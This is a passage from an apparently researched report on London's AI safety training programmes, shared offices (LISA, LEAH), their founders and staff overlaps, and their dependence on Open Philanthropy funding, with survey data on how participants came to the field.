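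In 2023 O'Rourke and McDougall planned to contact participants again after about six months. ARENA's reports on the fourth to eighth runs include no results from such a follow-up. Adding them would be the easiest improvement to make, because the 2024 participants have now had two years to find jobs and most have probably updated their online profiles.

A follow-up would still need a comparison group. ARENA could use applicants who only just failed the interview, but a better group would be the 17 people who won places on the two runs in the first half of 2026 and then could not come, mostly for personal reasons. They had passed the same tests as the participants. Some may have had a better offer or taken a place on a later run, and 17 is too few to detect a small effect. But if most of them were working in AI safety a year later, ARENA would have reason to doubt that it had changed many careers.

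ARENA can more safely claim to have strengthened people's existing intentions. Average confidence that AI safety was the right field rose from 7.4 to 8.7 out of 10 in the eighth run, and by about half a point in most earlier runs. Two people became less confident in 2024, which ARENA counted as a useful result because they had tested a career before committing to it. A reader objected that five weeks with all expenses paid is an expensive way to find that out when a weekend hackathon might do. People would learn less from a hackathon about whether they could do the work, but it would be enough for someone who found they hated programming.

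Participants also valued the people they met. When ARENA asked the eighth group for the most valuable thing they had gained, 18 of the 26 mentioned technical skills and 12 mentioned personal connections. Connections had ranked first for the sixth group. Participants can study the exercises anywhere, but in London they eat lunch and dinner with researchers from the organisations they hope to join.

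## Shared offices and research fellowships

ARENA's participants eat meals at LISA, which opened in September 2023 as a shared office for people working on AI safety. London already had a smaller shared office, the LEAH Coworking Space, which opened in 2022 for people whose projects had some connection with effective altruism. LEAH stands for "London EA Hub".

A shared office is most useful to people who have finished a course or a doctorate but do not yet work for an organisation. In LISA's founding statement, Fox, Brozowski and colleagues argued that many strong researchers get stuck at this point, because AI safety has few jobs and people who carry on alone get less done. Sharing an office lets them work near colleagues who can find the flaws in an idea over lunch. It also means that a new organisation of two or three people does not have to find its own premises. LISA offered help with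 visas as well.

The founders also wanted an alternative to California. They wrote that London was the only city outside the San Francisco Bay Area where all the major AI companies had offices, and that many engineers and researchers there were unwilling or unable to emigrate.

### Who gets a desk

LEAH was the easier office to get into. Arcadia Impact, the charity that runs it, asks applicants why they want a desk and how often they would come. People who plan to work there regularly for more than two months apply as permanent users, and others can apply to come about once a fortnight or during a short stay in London. In 2024 its users worked on animal welfare, global health, forecasting, biosecurity, AI or building the effective altruism movement. Students made about a fifth of visits.

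LISA's two directors and an advisory board of people from its tenant organisations judged applicants on their research ability, their agreement with its mission and their "cultural fit". An individual who wanted a permanent desk normally needed a record of good AI safety research or a convincing reference. LISA let some short-term visitors in free and charged long-term residents according to their circumstances.

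LISA originally had four kinds of member: affiliates, visitors, residents and organisations. By late 2025, its *Membership overview* described only two. Organisations could reserve desks or private rooms and run programmes in the building, while individuals could join as visitors, a category meant partly for people who mainly work elsewhere. LISA can withdraw membership from anyone at its discretion, including individual employees of a tenant or participants in a programme.

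Newcomers with no research record can still get into LISA through a programme. ARENA and several research fellowships run there, and their participants work there during the programme. The programmes therefore largely determine which newcomers meet the researchers at LISA.

| | LEAH | LISA |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | 2022 | September 2023 |
| Area of London | Farringdon | Old Street, after a move |
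| Main subjects | Any problem effective altruists work on | AI safety |
| Size | 25 desks, later 35 | Budgeted for 120 researchers |
| Typical user | Someone working alone or remotely | A member of a resident organisation or programme |

LISA's founders wrote that no other office in London hosted only AI safety professionals. LEAH was no exception, since it also hosted people working on other things. When the founders listed similar centres they hoped to work with, their British example was Trajan House in Oxford.

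Arcadia Impact was asked around the start of 2024 which office would suit a newcomer to London. It replied that LISA was more for people already doing relevant research, that most LEAH users came as individuals, and that a few people had signed up to both. The two offices had no official connection. In a 2025 interview with Gergő Gaspar, Arcadia's co-director Joe Hardie said that the offices had many of the same kinds of user, but that LEAH was smaller and tried to be cheaper. Gaspar, who used LEAH, thought it felt "a bit more EA".

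### What a desk costs

LEAH cost £140,090 in the year to mid-2024, or £467 a month for each desk. About three-quarters of this was rent, and most of the rest was food. LISA told potential funders that it needed $1.22 million a year to run a basic office for 120 researchers. That is about £8,000 a year per researcher, compared with £5,600 per desk at LEAH, but only LISA's figure includes staff wages.

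Arcadia Impact recorded 5,617 visits to LEAH in that year, with an average of about 18 per weekday, and thought its sign-in system missed around a fifth of visits. If so, the 25 desks were nearly full on weekdays. There is no equivalent count for LISA, but in early 2025 it had individual researchers from more than 50 other organisations and universities.

In June 2024, 57 LEAH users estimated that the office gave them an average of 6.8 extra productive hours a week. Arcadia valued each hour at $50 and put the total benefit at about £50,700 a month, over four times the office's cost. People are bad at judging how much they would have done at home, but at the same hourly rate, a gain of just over an hour and a half a week per user would have covered the costs, excluding the pay of the people who managed the office.

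Another test is what users will pay. Arcadia estimated that a typical user gained about £1,100 worth of work a month. It began charging in 2025 and expected fees to cover around a third of the costs, but about a year later it reported that they had covered only about 15%. This is weaker evidence against the survey than it may seem, because Arcadia gave free membership to students and people at small charities who could not afford to pay, and usage fell only slightly. Also, someone who does an extra hour's work on malaria does not earn an extra $50 with which to pay fees.

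### From lunch to a job

Jessica Rumbelow, who runs the research company Leap Labs, met her first full-time research employee, a former ARENA participant, either at LISA or at the office it grew out of. One participant in a MATS programme accepted a job with a LISA tenant, and several others began research projects with people they had not worked closely with before. BlueDot once found extra discussion leaders at LISA at the last minute for workshops with the British government.

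LISA published these accounts as testimonials from five tenants: Apollo Research, MATS, ARENA, Leap Labs and BlueDot. All five had someone on LISA's advisory board, so they were hardly neutral. Their examples are specific enough to believe, but they don't show how often a conversation over lunch leads to a job. Callum McDougall's testimonial for ARENA supports the case for sharing an office, but LISA wasn't responsible for all the benefits he describes. He mostly praises ARENA's second run, which took place in an office shared with MATS a few months before LISA opened.

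The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) listed five papers whose authors worked mainly from its offices, including one showing that a language model trained on "A is B" may fail to learn "B is A". All five came out in September or October 2023, so the authors must have done much of the work before LISA opened.

LEAH's users reported similar benefits on a smaller scale. One got a part-time job after meeting someone there, and others received introductions or encouragement to apply for jobs and grants. In a later survey of 39 users, the average respondent had made 9.5 new connections at the office and considered 4.7 of them "impactful". Like CEA's count of connections at its conferences, these figures do not show how many connections led to anything.

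The office can also help people who don't have a desk there. One reader of LISA's founding statement, who went to policy meetings in London, described travelling to four or five places in a day to see different people. LISA replied that its residents could invite visitors. A civil servant working with BlueDot already used the office regularly and could ask AI safety researchers questions in person.

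### LISA since 2025

LISA became a registered charity in January 2025. The Charity Commission's *SAFE AI LONDON LTD* gives its purposes as education in AI safety and protecting the public through the safe development, use and regulation of AI. These purposes do not mention effective altruism. Soon afterwards LISA, which had five full-time staff, advertised for its first chief executive on a salary of £95,000–125,000. Until then its operations director and research director had led it together.

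Most of LISA's early tenants did technical research or taught it, but the tenants have since become more varied. In spring 2026 LASR Labs, one of the fellowships that run there, named Apollo, BlueDot, ARENA and Pivotal among those working in the building. Its list that summer left out BlueDot and added IAPS, which researches AI policy, and Tarbell, which supports journalists who cover AI. BlueDot had moved its headquarters to San Francisco, but it may still have had people at LISA, since both lists gave only examples.

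LISA's scope is slightly broader than its name suggests. From August to October 2026 it hosted Pivotal's first fellowship on biodefence, which accepted people with no background in biology or AI safety. Biosecurity and AI safety already shared people and funders, so this was a smaller departure than a fellowship on malaria would have been.

LISA still has some contact with effective altruism. Its events in spring 2026 included a conversation with Will MacAskill, one of the movement's founders. Other organisations have copied the idea of a shared office. GovAI, for example, tried offering desks in a new London office in 2025.

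### How the London EA Hub became Arcadia Impact

Joe Hardie started an effective altruism group at Sussex University when he was new to the movement. Through it he met several people who wanted to organise such groups full-time after graduating. Open Philanthropy was then offering to pay for this work. London had large universities and few experienced organisers, so they set up there as the London EA Hub. They also took on an office that University College London's EA group had started, which became LEAH.

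Around the start of 2024 the organisation renamed itself Arcadia Impact, while its office kept the name LEAH. It did not explain the change, though sharing a name with its office must have been confusing. The new name dropped "EA", but Arcadia still supported EA groups at Imperial College, University College, King's College and the London School of Economics, which together had over 114,000 students. It trained the student organisers and ran retreats, and more than 200 students had applied to the groups' reading groups since it began. When it announced the new name, Arcadia also advertised for someone to lead this work.

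At the same time, Arcadia was recruiting a head of AI safety to run Safe AI London, which looked for students on technical courses at Imperial and University College, taught them about AI risk in reading groups, and encouraged them to apply to programmes such as ARENA. (It has no connection with LISA, whose legal name is Safe AI London Ltd.) A student at Imperial could therefore encounter Arcadia through both the EA group and an AI safety event without noticing.

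By 2025 Safe AI London was mostly a website and a newsletter. Arcadia had not lost interest in AI safety. Its staff had been busy with newer programmes for people with more experience, which Hardie thought had become easier to recruit because ChatGPT had made AI's abilities obvious. The new programmes included:

- LASR Labs, a full-time research fellowship
- a taskforce of software engineers, which contributed to the testing software of the UK AI Security Institute
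- Orion, a programme on AI governance that included a week of technical teaching for students with a policy background

Five of Arcadia's seven full-time staff worked mainly on AI programmes by then. Another ran support for student groups and a part-time research programme in which about 40 students could choose animal welfare or global health as well as AI. More than a year after the name change, Arcadia also still helped with the universities' introductory course on effective altruism, while the student programme named after AI safety was nearly dormant.

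The larger change came in early 2026. Arcadia reported that it had restructured its core programmes around AI safety, and it handed the office to Impact First, a new project within the same charity that helps students and young professionals find careers that do a lot of good. LEAH became the Impact First Coworking Space, which removed the last trace of "EA" from its name. Users probably noticed little else, since the office stayed in the same building and a desk still cost much less than in 2024.

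Someone who comes across Arcadia now may not learn this history. Escape the City's *Arcadia Impact*, a page on a job board, describes it as a charity that aims to make AI as safe as possible. That description fits most of its work, such as the unpaid, part-time research programme on AI governance it ran in summer 2026, which was open to people anywhere in the world. But Arcadia dropped the EA name about two years before it narrowed its main work to AI, and even then it kept a project for people who want to do good with their careers in general.

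### LASR Labs

Arcadia runs LASR Labs (London AI Safety Research Labs) at LISA rather than in its own office, which is too small for most large programmes. The programme suits people who want to join a technical AI safety team within the next year. The round that starts in January 2027 will last 13 weeks and pay £15,000 towards living costs, up from £11,000 in the summer 2026 round. It will also cover food and flights.

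Applicants send a CV and written answers, then take a skills test and have an interview. One round in 2025 attracted about 500 applications. Hardie said most participants already understood and cared about AI safety, and many had taken the AGI Safety Fundamentals course. Some were undergraduates, while others had spent ten years as engineers at Google or had a doctorate in chemistry or physics.

LASR Labs participants spend their first week comparing possible projects. The programme tells them that two equally well-executed projects can differ enormously in how much they matter. Effective altruists would say the same about charities, but every option here is about AI. Teams of three or four then spend 12 weeks writing a paper with a supervisor, who might come from Google DeepMind, the AI Security Institute or a university. McDougall, ARENA's founder, has been a supervisor.

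NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, accepted half of the papers from the spring 2025 round. LASR also reports that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security, but doesn't say how many alumni there are or how long this took. Many of them would probably have done so whatever the programme taught, since it can choose from 500 people, most of whom already want to work in the field. The papers are better evidence that participants learned to do research, because LASR's staff do not decide what NeurIPS accepts.

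### Pivotal and ERA

Pivotal Research was called the Swiss Existential Risk Initiative, or CHERI, until 2024. It said it changed the name because its work was no longer confined to Switzerland. That summer it moved its fellowship to LISA. One reader asked why, since London already had more such programmes and mainland Europe had few. Pivotal answered that Switzerland had only a small network of people working on global catastrophic risks. Pivotal had also learned that a fellowship lasting a few weeks a year could not build a new centre for the field, because the fellows left when it ended.

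The Pivotal fellowship lasts nine weeks and covers technical AI safety, AI governance and the overlap between AI and biology. In 2024 applicants proposed their own research, and Pivotal helped the successful ones find a mentor. Pivotal Research's *Applications open Pivotal 2025 Q3 Research Fellowship* (2025) instead invited people to apply to work with particular mentors on projects the mentors had already thought about. This gives beginners a better-planned project, but makes it harder for someone with an unusual idea to get in.

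| | LASR Labs, early 2027 | Pivotal, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 13 weeks | 9 weeks |
| Way of working | Teams of three or four | Each fellow has a mentor |
| Payment | £15,000, plus food and flights | £6,000–8,000, plus meals and £2,000 for housing and travel |
| Usual result | An academic paper | A paper or report of 10–20 pages |

According to Pivotal Research's *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London*, about 70% of recent fellows stayed beyond the nine weeks on funded extensions of up to six months. Extensions partly solve the problem that Pivotal had in Switzerland, since a fellow who spends eight months at LISA has much more time to find a job or a co-founder in London. They also make early results harder to interpret, because fellows on extensions are still doing AI safety research but have not necessarily found a job.

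By spring 2026 Pivotal had 129 alumni from seven rounds. Some had gone to the AI Security Institute, GovAI or Google DeepMind, and others had begun doctorates. A few had founded organisations, including Catalyze Impact, which by early 2025 was running its own programme at LISA. Pivotal does not say how many of the 129 work in AI safety. Fellows rated the programme 8.8 out of 10, but Pivotal warns that such scores are easy to game and are not the same as research impact.

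Pivotal's old name did not mention effective altruism, and neither did that of Cambridge's ERA, formerly the Cambridge Existential Risk Initiative. Pivotal dropped "existential risk" from its name, while ERA kept it. A civil servant or a machine learning researcher might also have found that phrase odd on a CV.

The three fellowships compete for applicants but are on friendly terms. LASR's advertisements recommend the other two, and Tilman Räuker managed technical AI safety research at ERA before he became a co-director of Pivotal. Räuker's fellow director, Tobias Häberli, who posts as tobias h, has written that many AI safety programmes accept only 1–5% of applicants, so anyone interested has good reason to apply to all three.

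## Who founded, staffed and paid for the new programmes

Effective altruist organisers founded BlueDot and Arcadia Impact. ARENA and LISA have weaker roots in the movement, but their founders have worked closely with people from BlueDot. Open Philanthropy has funded much of the work of all four, and between 2022 and 2025 it awarded them and OAISI, the Oxford student group, at least $37 million.

### Founders and leaders

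| Person | Part in the new programmes | Earlier role in effective altruism | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dewi Erwan | Co-founded BlueDot | Executive director of EA Cambridge | Chief executive of BlueDot |
| Jamie Bernardi | Co-founded BlueDot | Ran EA Cambridge's AI safety course | Left BlueDot's staff in 2024 |
| William Saunter | Co-founded BlueDot | Helped to run EA Cambridge's courses | Director of BlueDot |
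| Joe Hardie | Co-founded what became Arcadia Impact | Started the EA group at Sussex University | Co-director of Arcadia in 2025 |
| Callum McDougall | Founded ARENA | None known | Wrote new exercises for ARENA in 2026 |
| James Fox | Co-founded LISA | None known | LISA's research director in early 2025 |
| Mike Brozowski | Co-founded LISA | None known | LISA's operations director in early 2025 |
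| Ryan Kidd | Co-founded LISA | Discovered the movement during his doctorate | Trustee of LISA and co-director of MATS |

BlueDot is the programme that grew most clearly out of an earlier organisation, EA Cambridge. In its launch announcement, BlueDot Impact described its founders as the team mainly responsible for earlier rounds of the AGI Safety and Alternative Protein courses, and said they wanted an organisation that only ran courses. Leaving EA Cambridge therefore gave the team a new employer and a new name, but hardly changed who did the work. Arcadia began in much the same way, when student organisers found a funder to pay them to continue after they graduated. A former director of EA Switzerland had the original idea for Pivotal.

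"None known" does not mean "none", because student committees leave few public records. McDougall, Fox or Brozowski may have held a post that never appeared on a website. A list of someone's jobs at AI safety organisations can also leave out what mattered in their career. In BlueDot Stories' *Why AI Safety Needs Founders*, Kidd, who trained as a quantum physicist in Australia, describes how discovering effective altruism during his doctorate changed the direction of his career.

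Longterm Wiki's *BlueDot Impact record* describes a co-founder, apparently Bernardi, who took a break from BlueDot in 2024 for a fellowship at GovAI and then decided to stay in AI policy. In 2026 Companies House's *Company Overview for BLUEDOT IMPACT LTD (14964572)* still listed him as one of three people with "significant control", a legal term that usually means holding more than a quarter of the votes. The others are Saunter and, presumably, Erwan. As BlueDot grows, people with no connection to EA Cambridge may soon do most of its work, but the founders could still outvote them.

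Three of LISA's founders, Fox, Brozowski and Christian Smith, left its board on 25 July 2024, according to Endole, a company-information website. LISA adopted new articles of association the same day and became a registered charity six months later. Fox and Brozowski were still running LISA in early 2025. The three founders probably resigned from the board because English charities cannot normally pay their trustees a salary.

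LISA's current trustees are a mixture of insiders and outsiders. The Charity Commission's *Trustees SAFE AI LONDON LTD* lists six in 2026. The chair, Charles Ciumei KC, is a senior barrister. Kidd has stayed on, and Adam Gleave comes from FAR AI, an AI safety research organisation in California.

### The same names in several places

In *Announcing the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA)*, Fox, Brozowski and colleagues list the five members of LISA's founding advisory board: McDougall of ARENA, Bernardi of BlueDot, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, Jessica Rumbelow of Leap Labs, and Henry Sleight. The organisations on the board were all tenants, and LISA met the board often because it wanted them to feel heard and stay in the building.

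LISA consulted its tenants through this board, which also helped it decide whom to admit. McDougall and Bernardi therefore had some say over which other researchers could work in London's main AI safety office and who could take their own courses. LISA also consulted MATS mentors, doctoral supervisors and employers about applicants. That would have widened the range of opinion a little, though MATS mentors would often have known the same people.

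There are several other connections:

- Kidd helps to run MATS, which has used LISA's office for its London extension, and he is a trustee of LISA. He has an interest on both sides if the two disagree about money. Charities usually deal with this by asking the trustee to leave the room.
- Erwan advises would-be founders at MATS, according to MATS's *Dewi Erwan (BlueDot Impact)*, and he interviewed Kidd for BlueDot's podcast.
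- A Connor Campbell became a director of BlueDot in July 2025, according to Companies House, and someone of the same name became a trustee of LISA in March 2026. They are probably the same person.
- Fox, one of LISA's founders, lists ARENA's report on its fifth run and its advertisement for the sixth among his own posts on the forum LessWrong. ARENA was LISA's tenant at the time.
- BlueDot shares data about its students with Anthropic, GovAI and Constellation, an AI safety office in California, to help them find recruits. BlueDot Impact's *Case for Support 2024–2026* presents this as a benefit of the courses.

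These connections help a good student, because one person who thinks well of her can recommend her to most of the others, but a student who makes a poor impression has fewer places to start again. The same was true in 2022, when CEA and 80,000 Hours would have been near the centre of any list of such connections. None of the connections above depends on an organisation that uses the effective altruism name. Some of these people met through effective altruism, but there are now enough AI safety organisations for them to keep in touch without it.

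This much overlap could have arisen without anyone planning it. The field is small, and only a fraction of the people in it live in London and want to run a course or an office. Anyone looking for a trustee who understands the subject will soon find someone who already advises another programme.

### Open Philanthropy's grants

The funding is more concentrated than the staffing. These are the main grants that Open Philanthropy made to five of the organisations:

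| Recipient | Date | Amount | In dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot | Probably June 2022 | $2,009,000 | $2,009,000 |
| BlueDot | June 2023 | £300,000 | $388,890 |
| BlueDot | August 2024 | $2,468,511, after a reduction | $2,468,511 |
| BlueDot | Probably 2025, for three years | $25,649,888 | $25,649,888 |
| LISA | Probably November 2023, for two years | £640,000 | $821,248 |
| LISA | Uncertain | $237,000 | $237,000 |
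| LISA | July 2024 | £563,600 | $739,105 |
| LISA | March 2025 | £1,268,000 | $1,647,005 |
| Arcadia Impact | October 2024 | £1,256,600 | $1,635,580 |
| ARENA | November 2023 | About $98,000 | About $98,000 |
| ARENA | July 2024 | £245,895 | $318,272 |
| ARENA | After July 2024 | £817,200 | $1,000,000 |
| OAISI | By September 2025 (two grants) | £23,575 | $30,520 |

BlueDot received $30.5 million, LISA $3.4 million, Arcadia $1.6 million, ARENA $1.4 million and OAISI $30,520. BlueDot's three-year grant, which Good Ventures lists as general support, is more than twice as large as all the other grants combined.

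One of BlueDot's grants is easy to count twice. Open Philanthropy's *BlueDot Impact General Support 2024* lists it as $4,977,548 over two years. Longterm Wiki's *BlueDot Impact* has a later version of the same record, in which Open Philanthropy cut the amount by about half, to $2,468,511, in February 2025. The much larger grant most likely replaced the second year, so the cut probably does not reflect disappointment with BlueDot.

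The total is still too low because it leaves out a November 2023 grant to Arcadia, the two grants to the Cambridge fellowship now called ERA, and anything these organisations have received from Coefficient Giving since it took that name. It also leaves out money that went directly to their students.

Good Ventures describes OAISI's two grants as covering access fees for a shared office in Oxford. If the office was Trajan House, Open Philanthropy gave the student group money to pay Effective Ventures, which Open Philanthropy also funded. The £9,091 that Effective Ventures recorded for OAISI's desks and room bookings may have come from these grants.

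Open Philanthropy's descriptions of its grants changed over time, even for the same recipient. Good Ventures lists BlueDot's first grant under work to grow and empower "the EA community". A year later Open Philanthropy placed the next one under growing the community of people focused on "global catastrophic risk reduction", and it listed the two after that under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building". These changes came after Open Philanthropy renamed its own team, so they are little evidence of a change at BlueDot. But BlueDot was already teaching AI safety when its funder regarded the work as building effective altruism.

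In October 2024, Arcadia received a single grant for both effective altruism and AI safety work. It covered the LEAH office, effective altruism groups in London, LASR Labs and Safe AI London, according to Longterm Wiki. The grantmakers must have thought that these all served the same purpose, or at least that one organisation could be trusted with all of them.

LISA's $237,000 grant is an exception because it came from Open Philanthropy's programme on risks from advanced AI, which was separate from its community-building programme. LISA had therefore won support from two parts of the same organisation, which is slightly more reassuring than two grants from one part but much less reassuring than a grant from another funder.

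The grants also came close together. ARENA, Arcadia and LISA all received grants in November 2023. ARENA and LISA received their next ones in July 2024, and BlueDot received one in August. If Open Philanthropy had decided in 2024 to spend less on training, the ARENA bootcamp, the LISA office it worked in and the BlueDot course that prepared people for it would all have found out within a few weeks.

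### Money from elsewhere

In 2024 BlueDot sought $5 million from a range of donors. It hoped for six to nine gifts: one of over $2 million, two or three of $700,000 to $1 million, and three to five of $200,000 to $400,000. Each of the smallest gifts would have paid for one round of a course for 400 students. In August Open Philanthropy awarded BlueDot nearly $4.98 million, apparently almost all of the $5 million it reports raising that year.

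When BlueDot Impact put its total fundraising at $35 million, Open Philanthropy's four grants made up about 87% of it, or 94% if BlueDot was still counting the 2024 grant at its original size. All other funders, including any companies and governments, had therefore provided between 6% and 13%.

BlueDot Impact has since reported total funding of $71 million without naming the sources. Coefficient Giving's share has fallen to 43% if it gave none of the extra $36 million, and is about 94% if it gave all of it.

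A rougher estimate, based on ARENA's costs, suggests that it did not need much money from anyone but Open Philanthropy. The July 2024 grant works out at £7,500 a place for the fourth run. At that rate, the £817,200 that Open Philanthropy awarded next would pay for about 110 places, and ARENA taught 111 people in its fifth to eighth runs. The match is partly luck, since prices rise and the later grant may have been meant for a different period.

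LISA had told funders that it needed $1.22 million a year for a basic office. Its four grants total about 2.8 times that amount, which would have been enough to pay for the office from its opening in September 2023 until the middle of 2026. LISA also charges some of its residents, but its accounts for the year to June 2024 do not show how much income this brought in.

LISA's fees are a less independent source of money than they look. ARENA, LASR Labs and the MATS extension have all worked from its office, and all three have been funded by Open Philanthropy. If one of them pays for desks out of its grant, LISA can record the payment as earned income, but the money still comes from Open Philanthropy. Fees from Apollo Research or a university would be better evidence that people outside this circle value the office.

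LISA knew it needed more sources of funding. Its early 2025 advertisement for a chief executive listed "widening the donor base and developing revenue streams" among the duties. Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI* records a grant a month later, its largest to LISA so far. The grant made this need less urgent but increased LISA's dependence on one funder.

There is no good evidence that these programmes have become less dependent on Open Philanthropy since they stopped using the effective altruism name. At Arcadia, the share of funding from other sources has risen in only one small part of the budget, the office, which went from charging nothing to covering about 15% of its costs through fees. BlueDot seems to have depended more on Open Philanthropy than the Long-Term Future Fund did in 2022, when that fund was openly effective altruist and got about 45% of its money from Open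 Philanthropy.

### What one funder can decide

Coefficient Giving does not gain formal control of the organisations that depend on its funding. It cannot dismiss BlueDot's directors or LISA's trustees, and the people with significant control of BlueDot include two of its founders. Most of BlueDot's and LISA's money was for general support, so they could decide how to spend it. Arcadia and OAISI had less freedom because their grants were for a specific office or specific projects. 80,000 Hours formed a closer tie to the funder than any of them when it appointed an Open Philanthropy employee to one of its new boards.

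A funder can still have a large effect by deciding whether to fund an organisation again. On 30 June 2024 LISA had £25,770 in the bank, according to Endole, enough to run the office it was planning for about ten days at about £80,000 a month. LISA was not insolvent, since its assets, which presumably included money others owed it, exceeded its debts by £303,040. In July Open Philanthropy awarded it £563,600. LISA's leaders would probably not have ignored strong advice from Open Philanthropy that summer, even if nobody made it a condition of funding.

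A funder's effect on a programme's choices is harder to detect. BlueDot stopped teaching about alternative proteins and kept AI and biosecurity. The funder may have influenced that decision, since a team responsible for global catastrophic risks would have had little reason to pay for a course on meat substitutes. But BlueDot's founders may have cared more about AI anyway, and BlueDot could have applied to Open Philanthropy's separate programme on farm animal welfare. The grant records are consistent with either explanation, and only the people who made the decision could say which is right.

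The funding also does not show that staff or students agree with the donor. A machine learning engineer can take a free course without knowing who paid for it, just as a scientist can accept a government grant without supporting the government. One donor may provide a large share of a programme's income because other donors are not interested. Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* says the funder may reject promising applicants who have found equivalent support elsewhere, because it wants its money to make a difference. If it treats organisations the same way, it will give most to those that other donors will not fund.

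Its grants to individuals extend its influence beyond the programmes. Alexandra Souly was a software engineer at Microsoft when she took a BlueDot course and decided to work on AI safety. A grant from the funder then let her leave her job and take a master's degree in machine learning at University College London. After an internship in California, she joined the UK AI Security Institute, where she tests whether advanced models can be misused or show signs of misalignment. She relied on the same funder, directly or through BlueDot, until she took this government job.

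In May 2026 Coefficient Giving announced that it would assess applications for these grants jointly with BlueDot for several weeks, while keeping the final decision. BlueDot runs a similar scheme of its own. Sharing the work is sensible if both have too many applications to read, and BlueDot may know some of the applicants from its courses. But for someone who applies to both schemes, the two assessments may not be fully independent, because an assessor who misjudges one application could easily misjudge the other.

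Coefficient Giving may itself become less dependent on one source of money. For most of its history as Open Philanthropy, it served mainly Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. When it changed its name in November 2025, it was running 13 funds on different subjects that were open to other donors, according to Longterm Wiki. New donors would protect BlueDot and LISA if Moskovitz and Tuna lost interest. They would be less help to an applicant whose proposal Coefficient Giving's staff had rejected, since the same staff would still advise on where the money went.

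## Whether participants and culture are still effective altruist

The founders of several of these programmes came from effective altruism, as did most of the money, but this does not show what participants believe. More of them now seem to come to AI safety without going through effective altruism first, though there is little evidence for this. The programmes have kept some of the movement's habits, such as retreats, large conferences and ranking risks against each other, but they no longer spend much of the training comparing AI with problems such as malaria. Nobody seems to have counted how many participants give away part of their income or avoid meat.

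### How people came to AI safety

In 2023 Open Philanthropy surveyed 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. They included employees of AI companies, staff at policy and training organisations, and some promising beginners. In one open-ended question, Open Philanthropy asked them to name the four things that had mattered most to their careers.

| Influence | Share who named it |
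|---|---|
| A university group | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 20% |
| EA Global and regional EA conferences | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing, much of it on AI risk | 11% |
| Will MacAskill's writing | 5% |
| MATS | 2% |
| The online AGI Safety Fundamentals course | 2% |

Some of the university groups were probably AI safety groups, so the 25% does not measure effective altruism alone. But 80,000 Hours and the conferences were both part of the movement, and far more people named each of them than the five who named the course that BlueDot grew out of.

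The survey mainly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, when AI safety courses were new and small. Open Philanthropy also found some respondents through organisations that did this kind of recruiting, and people may think first of a funder's own programmes when the funder is asking. The results describe the old route reasonably well but are a poor guide to people who applied to ARENA in 2026.

Asya Bergal, who works on the team behind the survey, wrote in 2026 that before 2023 many more people had come to AI safety through effective altruism. She thought it was now more common for people to come to AI safety directly. As a grantmaker who reads applications all year, she is well placed to notice such a change, but this was an impression and she gave no figures.

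Bergal also published the career histories of nine people whose work she admired. Five had been involved in effective altruism early on. Catherine Brewer found 80,000 Hours before university, joined Oxford's EA group, and argued about AI with friends there. Someone in the group told her to apply for the Cambridge fellowship now called ERA, which led to a fellowship at GovAI and then a job at Open Philanthropy. Effective altruism does not come up in Adam Kaufman's history. He joined a reading group run by Harvard's AI safety society, met the head of Redwood Research at one of its retreats, and now works at Redwood.

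Effective altruism does appear in some of the others. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded Apollo Research, began with Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and later lived on a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund. Gabriel Wu, now at OpenAI, started with a book by Toby Ord, one of the movement's founders. Someone can therefore use the movement's books and money without joining it. Bergal picked all nine herself, so the five-to-four split can't be used to estimate the proportions in the field.

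Other surveys address the question indirectly. AE Studio, a technology company that does some alignment research, surveyed alignment researchers and effective altruists separately in 2024. About 375 people took part, according to AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*. Around 125 of them answered the survey of researchers, which *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* describes. The two groups differed sharply in how involved they were in alignment, but this was to be expected because AE Studio had recruited them through different channels. Current involvement in alignment also does not show how someone first heard of it.

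The connection is easier to see at the top of the field. In 2026 CEA ran a summit for people it regarded as leaders and key thinkers on existential risk and AI safety, and *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports responses from 59 of them. One reader complained that the guests had been chosen partly for sharing the outlook of "EA/Constellation/Trajan House", which he thought represented perhaps 30% of thinking on the subject. The person who ran the survey accepted this as fair for an event about existential risk. Constellation and Trajan House are shared offices in California and Oxford, and their names have become shorthand for a set of opinions, at least among critics.

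There appear to be no published British figures on how AI safety trainees first came to the field, or on how many consider themselves effective altruists. The nearest British data concern teenagers. Leaf's *Empirical data on how teenagers hear about EA* covers 63 young people who had taken part in Leaf's programmes and already knew of effective altruism. They had most often heard of it from Leaf itself, from Non-Trivial or at school, none of which features as prominently in surveys of the wider movement. Leaf's own students were likely to mention Leaf, but the result is still a reason not to use surveys of established members to guess how the next group will arrive.

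ARENA judged its seventh run by whether it found good participants, taught them useful skills, integrated them into the AI safety community and sped up their move into the field. It can meet these aims without knowing anyone's views on effective altruism. But programmes could easily find out by asking participants, after admission, where they first heard of AI safety and whether they identify with the movement. The two questions would take a minute to answer. If they were asked before admission, applicants might guess which answer the selectors preferred.

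### Comparing problems

Effective altruists in 2022 disagreed, and expected to disagree, about which problem mattered most. In that year's EA Survey, global poverty and AI risk received the highest ratings, with biosecurity close behind, according to *EA Survey Cause Prioritization*. Two years later, the movement's leaders still wanted to divide its resources among several problems. On average, respondents to the *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey* would have put 27% into AI, 16% into global health and 15% into farmed animals.

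That argument hardly comes up on the AI safety courses. People still ask where the next pound or person would do most good, but they now ask it within AI. The summit survey included a question about whether people working on existential risk should shift resources between dangers. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more effort on the risk that people use AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent dictatorship. They leaned slightly towards spending less on the older worry that AI systems themselves will take over.

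Respondents could choose up to three kinds of work that most needed significantly more resources. An effective altruist from 2015 would recognise this exercise, though not the list of options. Only 15% chose technical AI safety research, which came tenth out of 14, well behind advocacy and policy. That is awkward for British programmes such as ARENA and LASR Labs, which train people for technical research. But the question was about extra resources, not total importance, so respondents may have thought technical research was already growing fast enough.

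### Retreats and conferences

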